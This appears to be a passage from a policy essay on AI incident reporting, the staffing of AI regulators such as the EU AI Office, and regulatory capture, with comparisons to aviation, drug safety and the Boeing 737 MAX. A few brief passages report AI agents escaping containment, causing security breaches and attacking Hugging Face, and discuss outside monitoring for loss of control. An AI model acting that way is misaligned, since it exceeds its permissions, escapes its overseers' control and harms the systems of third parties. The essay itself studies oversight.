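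NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than an office with two or three analysts could read. The reporting system also keeps the people who read reports separate from those who punish. NASA can't order a remedy, so it depends on the FAA to act.

The FAA does not always act on reports in time. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft came close to each other near that airport. The FAA had the information needed to spot the danger but had not changed the helicopter route.

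The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has more direct power. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It can fine companies that fail to report properly and push manufacturers to recall vehicles. When a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company's crash reports left out the dragging, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The case shows that an agency needs a way to check the reports it receives.

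NHTSA's order to report crashes gives its defects office more information but no more time to review it, and the office has struggled for years. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found weaknesses in how the office collected and analysed safety data. One employee did the first screening of hundreds of consumer complaints a day and set most of them aside. A 2023 review found that the office was still missing its own deadlines for investigations.

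NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to change the software. Four months later, the agency opened another inquiry into whether the change had worked. This example is useful for AI because NHTSA can require a change and then check it, a power the Office of Emergency Services lacks under SB 53's reporting section. But the 28 months between investigation and recall would be a long time for an AI model, which a company may replace several times in that period.

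### When few reports mean little

People who work in drug safety have the longest experience of running reporting systems with few reports and few analysts. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects to a national centre, which sends the reports to a World Health Organization database. Ampadu and colleagues found in 2016 that African countries, with around 16 percent of the world's population, had contributed less than one percent of the reports in that database. This low share is not good evidence that medicines were many times safer there, partly because many of those countries had joined only recently and their people took fewer medicines.

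Reporting is incomplete in rich countries too. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent. Suppose 10,000 people take a drug that has a dangerous side effect in one patient in a thousand. About ten will suffer it, but if doctors report only 6 percent of cases, the centre should expect 0.6 reports. The chance that it receives at least three, enough to suggest a pattern, is about 2 percent, so even a careful analyst there would almost always see nothing unusual.

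Poorer countries often have trouble with the later jobs too. In a 2010 survey of 55 low- and middle-income countries by Olsson and colleagues, national centres reported shortages of money and trained staff. In 2022, doctors in The Gambia did the triage and noticed that young children were dying of kidney failure after taking cough syrup. But the investigation depended on other countries, because The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the medicine and officials had to send samples abroad. The World Health Organization issued a global alert in October, after dozens of deaths.

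The same arithmetic applies to AI. If i is the number of incidents, d the share that a company detects, t the share of those that meet the legal trigger and s the share of those that it sends in, the agency receives

i × d × t × s

reports. With 1,000 incidents, a company that detects half of them, a trigger that covers 2 percent and 80 percent compliance, the agency receives eight reports. Widening the trigger to cover 20 percent raises the number to 80 without making the systems any more dangerous. These figures are invented, but they show why an official who boasts of a low count should first explain what produced it.

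Public databases reduce dependence on the companies. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The increase could reflect more dangerous systems, more people using them or more journalists writing about them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* therefore proposes estimating harm separately from exposure. Databases built from news reports also miss incidents that journalists don't cover. For example, the OECD's monitor has an entry on OpenAI's escaped agents, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), but software generated it from press coverage after the incidents had become public.

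*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more active search, in which independent monitors could collect users' conversations that show an AI system misbehaving and watch for unexpected network connections. The proposal is based on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and has not been tested on a confirmed loss of control. The paper acknowledges that outsiders can't reliably detect a loss of control in real time, because the best evidence is in companies' private logs. Outside monitoring could still give an agency a reason to ask why it had received no report.

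### Reports that nobody reads

A report may be useful later even if nobody acts on it. It establishes what a company knew and when, which can help a court decide whether the company was negligent. A journalist can compare it with public statements, and an investigator can look for a pattern that the first reader missed. A company that expects this may be more careful about which reports it ignores.

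The car industry provides good evidence for this. A Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash in 2006 linked a faulty General Motors ignition switch to airbags that had failed to open. NHTSA had the report by 2007 but did not act on the link. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014. Congressional investigators found the trooper's report that year and used it to show what the agency had missed. This helped to hold people to account, but years too late for many of the victims. The company's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

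SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. According to CalMatters (2025), legislators and the governor may receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed, while the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary. A court could probably still order a company to produce its copy, but a plaintiff would first need to suspect that one existed. Journalists will therefore get much less from California's reports than from the emails that Australia's parliament published.

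Secrecy can be useful, since pilots file reports partly because NASA promises them confidentiality. NASA also publishes individual accounts without names so that outsiders can study them. California could do something similar for AI incidents, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might often guess which company was involved.

An office too small to investigate an incident could at least require developers to preserve the relevant logs for a later investigator. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August because it could still search its records of agent runs from June. A short statement in a state portal would not have allowed anyone else to find it.

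## Do AI regulators have enough staff for their duties?

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers over AI developers than the office that receives California's incident reports. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) traces these powers to Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff and cut the company off from the EU market. Providers' duties had begun a year earlier, so the office could not enforce them for the first twelve months.

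The office started using its powers quickly. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

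A regulator needs few people to send questions but many more to check the answers. An open letter that Uuk summarises points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used or how its model scored in a test.

### What the 36 people do

Five days before the enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using them had 36 people. Others then repeated the number as if it were the EU's whole enforcement staff. For example, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) describes 36 officials regulating AI for the entire EU.

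The whole office is about four times as large. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament in mid-2026 that it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In September the New York Times also put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The 36 is therefore most likely an older or narrower count of the safety unit, perhaps one that left out assistants or people who had not yet started.

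But not all of the office's 140 staff regulate AI companies. Of the six units listed in data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, only the safety and compliance units deal mainly with enforcement. The other four work on robotics and research, innovation policy, health, and socially useful applications of AI. If the 100 people outside the safety unit were split equally among the other five units, compliance would have about 20 people, and the two enforcement units would have about 60 in total.

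The office has also grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In early 2024 the Commission told member states that it had no additional money for the office in the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget, and countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked for reassurance about staffing, Euronews (2024) reported. That May the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it opened in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), but the office reached that number about two years late.

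Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes why the office was struggling to recruit as of autumn 2025. It advertised salaries equivalent to $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and there was pressure to balance nationalities. The safety unit had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024.

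On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies, McNeil reported. The safety unit still had about 40 people in September, so the new staff had either not arrived or gone to other units.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders, a Czech news site that gives no breakdown of the figure. That would mean hiring 124 more people, or roughly 28 to 36 a year depending on whether the deadline is the start or the end of 2030, plus replacements for anyone who leaves. Between autumn 2025 and mid-2026 the whole office grew by only about 15. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

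### What outside contractors add

In 2025 the AI Office prepared a €9.08 million tender for technical help, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six lots covered one kind of risk each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. For each, contractors would run workshops, build tests, write a standard risk assessment procedure and monitor the risk over time. The sixth lot was for software to run tests on AI agents.

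If an expert costs €200,000 a year including overheads, €9.08 million would pay for about 45 person-years of work, such as 15 people for three years. That would be a large addition to a unit of 40, though a smaller one if the contractors spent much of the money on computing.

Contractors are most useful for building a test that the office can run many times. They can't decide whether a result amounts to a breach of the law, so officials still have to understand the test well enough to defend it against a company's lawyers. Many qualified people also work for AI developers or want to, so the office would have to check contractors for conflicts of interest.

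The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### The national authorities

The AI Office deals mainly with general-purpose models. Authorities in the 27 member states will do most of the work on high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each state to give its authorities adequate money, staff and equipment. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks, and the state must review these needs every year. Laws rarely address competence and time, two of the five requirements for an overseer, this explicitly.

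Article 70 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many staff are enough. At least 12 member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their authorities, according to the trade publication Forkast. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing. The two figures measure different steps, so a state could have chosen its authorities without notifying the Commission. Italy and Hungary had also missed a separate deadline in November 2024 for naming bodies that protect fundamental rights.

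Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who helped draft the Act, blamed a lack of money and talent. He said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that paid better. Postponing the high-risk rules has given these states more time but no more money. States that are late add to the AI Office's work, because it also has to support the national bodies.

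Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has divided the work among 15 authorities, as The Irish Times (2026) noted in an editorial. They include the data protection and communications regulators. A good argument for this is that a medical regulator can already recognize a dangerous device and has inspectors who visit manufacturers. Training those inspectors in AI may be easier than teaching a new AI agency about medicine.

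But specialists are harder to share when they are spread across 15 organisations. If each authority needs two AI experts, so that one can cover for the other, Ireland would need 30, even if there were only enough work for ten. A central pool that lent experts to each authority would need fewer, though the authorities might compete for them whenever a major incident affected several sectors.

### The British and American institutes

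The UK's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the EU's safety unit but much less power. It employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It could pay more than the ordinary civil service and hire people of nearly any nationality. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, although the two sums may not cover the same period. At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025. But Rost observed in early 2026 that the institute had no authority to make a company disclose anything or delay a release.

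The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement standards and does not regulate AI companies. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute. That is less than a fifth of the AI Office's figure above. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave the center its current name and assigned it to test models under voluntary agreements that developers could leave.

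The British institute probably found it easier to recruit partly because it didn't regulate anyone. Researchers could spend their time on experiments instead of enforcement cases, and companies had less reason to send lawyers to every meeting. The AI Office also needs more staff for each case than an advisory institute that only tests and publishes its findings, because the Office must prove a violation, hear the company's defence and be ready to justify its decision in court.

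### How many people would it take to evaluate the models?

Nobody has published a detailed estimate of the AI Office's evaluation workload, as far as the public debate about the 36 people shows, but a rough one is easy to make. Let m be the number of models the office evaluates in a year, r the number of risk areas it tests in each model, and w the staff-weeks it spends on each area. Let f be the share of their time that staff can spend on evaluations, after meetings, legal work and information requests. If a person works 44 weeks a year, the office needs

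(m × r × w) / (44 × f)

people. The tender's five risk areas suggest a value of 5 for r. The value of w is harder to choose. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 staff-weeks for one question at one company. Ten staff-weeks would be a more modest test, perhaps one that reuses software the contractors have built.

| What the office does | Models a year | Risk areas | Staff-weeks per area | People needed if f = 1 | People needed if f = 0.5 |
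|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest tests in the two most worrying areas | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Modest tests in every area | 10 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 23 |
| Tests in every area as long as METR's assessment | 10 | 5 | 27.5 | 31 | 63 |
| The same, for every new version | 25 | 5 | 27.5 | 78 | 156 |

If 36 people could spend half their time on testing, they could give ten models a modest test in every area and have some capacity left over, but they could not test them in as much depth as METR examined Anthropic. The last row comes close to the 160 people that the think tanks requested, but this doesn't support their figure, because other equally reasonable assumptions would give a different result.

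The staffing estimate assumes that every updated model needs a complete new evaluation. If only five of the 25 releases are new models, and each of the other 20 is an update that takes a fifth of the work, the workload is equivalent to nine full evaluations and the office needs 56 people instead of 156. But the office would have to know in advance which updates were minor, and developers have an incentive to describe every update as minor.

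The office's capacity also depends on how much contractors can do. If the tender paid for 15 full-time evaluators and the 36 staff spent half their time on evaluations, the office would have the equivalent of 33 full-time evaluators, just enough to cover the 31 needed for ten deep evaluations a year.

Even so, an annual average does not show busy periods. Each deep evaluation of a model takes 137.5 staff-weeks. If three developers released new models in the same month, the equivalent of 18 full-time officials would need 23 weeks to finish all three evaluations, by which time at least one model might have a successor.

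The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate their own models, so the AI Office doesn't have to do all this testing. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model itself if the documents it has requested are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. An office that mostly reads companies' reports and tests a few claims could manage with far fewer people than the table's last two rows suggest, but it would depend heavily on the companies' honesty, which is the weakness the open letter identifies.

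Evaluations are also only part of the office's workload. It works with national authorities to supervise bans on certain uses of AI, and it handles tips from whistleblowers and complaints from the public and from companies that build on other firms' models. It will also enforce rules for some AI systems as well as models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the procedures. In autumn 2025 Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the whole office. Setting f at 0.5 may therefore be too high.

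### Would more inspections find more?

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether a regulator with more inspectors would catch more violations. They worked with the same pollution regulator in Gujarat that took part in the audit experiment. It had too few staff to inspect plants as often as its own rules required. The researchers chose about half of 960 plants at random, and the regulator received the resources to inspect those plants at least as often as required. It continued to inspect the others as it saw fit.

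Inspectors visited the randomly chosen plants, and cited them for violations, more than twice as often as the others. The extra resources were therefore a success by the measures that agencies usually put in their annual reports. But the regulator did not find more plants with pollution at least five times the limit, and it did not impose more of the costly penalties that plants feared. Compliance with the standards rose only slightly, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

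The inspectors' own choices explain the result. Before the experiment, they had chosen to visit the plants they suspected most, and had found most of the extreme polluters that way. The added visits went to randomly chosen plants, which usually polluted less. Duflo and colleagues used records of about 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator to estimate what inspections cost the plants, including the expense of cleaning up to avoid a penalty. On average, an inspection in the treatment group cost the plant about half as much as one in the control group.

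This doesn't mean that Gujarat's regulator had enough staff. The experiment assigned extra visits at random, and inspectors might have achieved more with the same resources if they had chosen which plants to visit. The experiment also left penalties unchanged. The regulator seldom imposed costly penalties on plants slightly above the limit, so finding more of those plants had little effect.

The AI Office knows which few companies develop the most advanced models, whereas Gujarat's inspectors had thousands of possible targets and years of local knowledge. The office's difficulty is knowing what to look for inside each company. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. An official who knew the company well might have asked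 the right question earlier, but the office would need more staff to develop that knowledge.

Extra staff would not have solved the legal problem in that case. The attack began during testing, and the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release, the New York Times reported in the article that Uuk summarises, so it was unclear whether the office could have acted. More time and skill are of limited use to someone who lacks authority, as with the official in Telangana who had no new food card to issue.

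The Gujarat results suggest that the office should be careful about how it uses new recruits. If it hired 40 people to send the same questionnaire to smaller providers, it could report a lot of activity but learn little about the most dangerous models. The same people might find more by spending several months on one developer's records, computing use and internal models. Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because without them the office could not tell whether it suspected the right companies.

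### Is selective enforcement enough?

Few regulators check everyone they oversee. Tax authorities, for example, audit a small share of returns, yet most people pay most of what they owe. A defender of the AI Office could argue that it needs only enough staff to make breaking the rules not worth the risk. AI Founders expects the office to enforce the rules this way, responding mainly to complaints while it remains small.

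A company that cares only about money will comply if the probability of a fine, p, multiplied by the size of the fine, F, is greater than the cost of complying, C, so p must exceed C/F. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If compliance costs €6 million, the company will comply when the chance of the maximum fine is above 2 percent. A team of 36 could plausibly create that much risk for a small group of large developers.

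The required probability rises if the company expects a smaller fine. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, especially for a first violation. If the company expects to pay €30 million, the probability has to be 20 percent. That is the combined probability that the office opens a case, finds the violation and wins in court. If the office investigates a third of the developers, finds half of their violations and wins 80 percent of its cases, the combined probability is about 13 percent, and the company can expect to save money by breaking the rule.

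Better staff would raise the last two probabilities. Winning one difficult case might influence other companies more than dozens of information requests, because it would show that the office can understand a model and defend its conclusions. Such a case might occupy much of the safety unit for a year, though, and the other developers would know that. The threat to remove a model from the market may be more effective than the fine, but the Commission would have to be willing to take a popular product away from European users.

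Complaints are also an uncertain way to select cases. New York's consumer agency relied on them to enforce the hiring software law and received almost none. The AI Office may do better because its confidential whistleblower channel reaches people who work for or with the developers and know much more than a rejected job applicant. Someone in the office still needs the time and expertise to recognise a serious tip.

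Deterrence works only on violations that a developer could have avoided and knows the office might discover. It gives the developer a reason to run the required tests and report the results accurately. It does much less about a dangerous capability that the developer's own tests have missed, because the developer doesn't know there is anything to fix. Finding that capability takes someone outside the company with time to run a different test.

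## How can an overseer be captured by those it oversees?

An agency with plenty of skilled staff can still fail the public if it serves the companies it regulates. Critics call this regulatory capture, but they often use the term for ordinary lobbying, honest mistakes and rules they dislike as well. Hiring more inspectors may help an understaffed agency but do nothing for a captured one, so reformers have to know which problem an agency has.

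### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can seek four things from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought it would usually prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms to share them. America's Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not approved a new trunk airline since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

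Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, though it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He held that researchers should deduce the purpose of a regulation from its effects. But almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some.

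Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more narrowly. Regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry's own intent and action must be the cause. A person who alleges capture should therefore provide three things:

- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- evidence that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest
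- evidence that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

The first is difficult because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket using the statute's purpose as the standard. The third rules out much popular evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission, because it would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it contains only a prediction.

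They also describe "corrosive" capture, which Stigler's theory neglected. In this kind of capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, instead of acquiring rules that keep competitors out. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where the regulation does less good than it should but still more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If so, finding some capture is usually a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it.

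Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since firms seldom write down their intentions. The definition also excludes an official who has gradually come to think like the industry without any firm having planned it, although the public may be no better protected than if a firm had.

### Telling a thin agency from a captured one

A captured overseer and an incompetent one can look the same from outside. Both miss violations, issue few penalties and accept what companies tell them. New York's weak enforcement of its hiring software law, for instance, would suit an employer with something to hide, but it does not establish capture, because the failings the State Comptroller described were reliance on complaints and unused expertise, not pressure from employers.

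Several kinds of evidence can help separate the two, though each can mislead.

| Evidence | Suggests a thin agency | Suggests a captured agency | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Some decisions are too strict and others too lenient | Nearly all errors favour the industry | Firms supply the data or appeal strict decisions |
| Internal records | Staff never noticed the problem | Staff noticed, and managers overruled them after hearing from the firm | Managers may have had good reasons |
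| Effect of more staff | The agency finds and corrects more | The agency finds more but acts on little of it | New staff may look in the wrong places |
| The firm's behaviour | It hides problems from the agency | It asks for favourable decisions and gets them | A firm can do both |

Suppose a reviewer finds 40 wrong decisions, and 36 of them favour industry. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least that lopsided in industry's favour would be less than one in ten million. Carelessness alone is therefore a poor explanation. Capture could produce this split, but so could appeals, because companies get wrongly strict decisions corrected while few members of the public hear about wrongly lenient ones. Internal records are better evidence of capture because they can show what officials knew when they decided.

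### How companies gain influence

The most visible channel is lobbying and campaign money. Companies can meet officials, fund campaigns, and support or threaten the politicians who control an agency's budget. A regulator that wants to enforce a rule may hold back for fear of a political or legal fight, even if no one has offered it a favour.

Staff also move between agencies and companies. An official who hopes for an industry job has a reason to avoid offending future employers, and one who came from industry may share its assumptions. But hiring from industry can also bring an agency knowledge it could not get otherwise, so an official's work history is weak evidence of whether they are loyal to the agency or to industry.

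Dependence on information is harder to avoid. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask those with expertise, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies who supply it have their own interests at stake. A company can influence policymakers without lying, by choosing which results to share, which risks to discuss and which measure of safety to use.

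Finally, an agency can delegate the checking to the firm it regulates. This resembles a factory paying its own auditor, except that the checker is the firm's employee and acts with the regulator's authority.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the legal authority to certify aircraft, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives judge on the FAA's behalf whether designs meet its requirements. Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers.

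On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

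On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. Less than five months later, the same sequence began on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and 157 people died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

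The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

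The authorized representatives did not close this gap. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of another function, speed trim, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016, more than two years before the first crash, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not make adequate design changes in response, and the representative did not pass the concerns on to the FAA.

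The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. An inspector who checked only for compliance would therefore have found little wrong. But the Office also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

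The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Its best evidence comes from other Boeing designs. Several career officials documented cases in which FAA technical experts judged a design potentially unsafe and FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's urging. In a draft internal survey, 43 percent of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report safety problems.

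MCAS itself is a less clear case of capture. Boeing would have had less need to hide things from the FAA if it could count on the agency's approval, so the concealment suggests that Boeing thought an informed FAA might object. The FAA also lacked engineering resources, and according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021), it was still struggling with this two years after the second crash. Missing information and delegates with conflicts of interest explain most of what went wrong with MCAS before certification, even if no FAA official knowingly put Boeing first.

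That explanation doesn't cover what happened after the FAA learned of the danger. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. These tests were meant to help decide whether the aircraft could fly again. The committee also reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

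In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including the possible failures of any system that can operate the flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA approves each of the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and company managers may not interfere with their work. The FAA may not delegate decisions on a critical design feature until it has checked the underlying assumptions about how people will behave, such as how quickly a pilot will react.

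Congress thus kept delegation but tried to give the FAA more information and its delegates more independence. According to the House Transportation Committee (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, was urging the FAA in February 2021 to carry out the new law without delay. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on new technology in changed versions of older aircraft.

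### How AI companies influence policy

Frontier AI has no equivalent of an FAA certificate, so companies have mostly influenced which rules governments write. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They excluded anyone then employed by a company that developed general-purpose models. Interviewees saw a list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

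| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These counts show what a small, non-random group of experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. The experts' explanations are more informative. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said companies like to argue about technical details because they can produce more statistics than anyone else in the room. Others described companies that present their voluntary safety policies as a model for legislation, which can set the terms of the debate before legislators draft anything.

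Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about their influence. When asked what capture would look like, most described weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that most concerned Stigler. One of the three doubted that legal barriers would matter much in an industry where a single training run could cost billions of dollars.

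The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but some experts also stressed innovation, and others fairness or community empowerment. Under Carpenter and Moss's proposed test, these experts could agree on every fact about a company's lobbying and still disagree about whether it amounted to capture.

A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow industry to control what regulators know. It examined 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were burying agencies in technical material, their comments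 should have contained more of it.

The study covers only what commenters supplied, so it can't show what officials believed or detect private meetings. Wei and colleagues cite research finding that 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023 represented industry. A company with good private access to officials has less reason to put its best evidence in a public comment.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 examples of them in 100 news articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common patterns were persuasive stories, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and contested interpretations or violations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

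The catalogue is useful as a list of tactics, but its 249 examples can't be counted as 249 captured decisions. A company that tells a minister that regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence the minister, and may be right in a particular case. To establish capture, someone would have to show that the minister changed a policy as a result and that the change harmed the public.

### Spending, mandates and staff in 2025 and 2026

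Political spending by the AI industry has grown since the interviews. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

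These donations show that the industry has no single position, but not that either side bought a vote. A company that asks for regulation deserves the same scrutiny as one that opposes it, because it may want the law to require everyone to do what it already does. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies could do this to raise their competitors' costs while adding little to their own.

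Governments also changed the purpose of their AI institutes. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US Commerce Department renamed its own institute that June and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The department presented the change as a move away from regulation.

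Many companies could welcome the American change, but that does not establish capture. An elected administration that openly favoured lighter regulation made the change, and Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation through elected politicians less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation by an agency that departs from its statute. A critic would also need evidence that companies' efforts caused an appreciable part of the change.

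Europe's delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules raises the same difficulty. Companies had lobbied against parts of the Act, and Birhane and colleagues note that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen moved in October 2025 from calling for "simplification" to explicitly advocating deregulation. But many member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules, so even committed supporters of the Act had a reason to accept a delay.

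Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Her move is not evidence that she favoured the company while in office. Direct influence is better documented in the case of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who helped found the AI company Mistral. Wei and colleagues report that he then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would exempt Mistral from some requirements. But the lobbying is easier to prove than its effect on the final law.

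### Knowledge and distance

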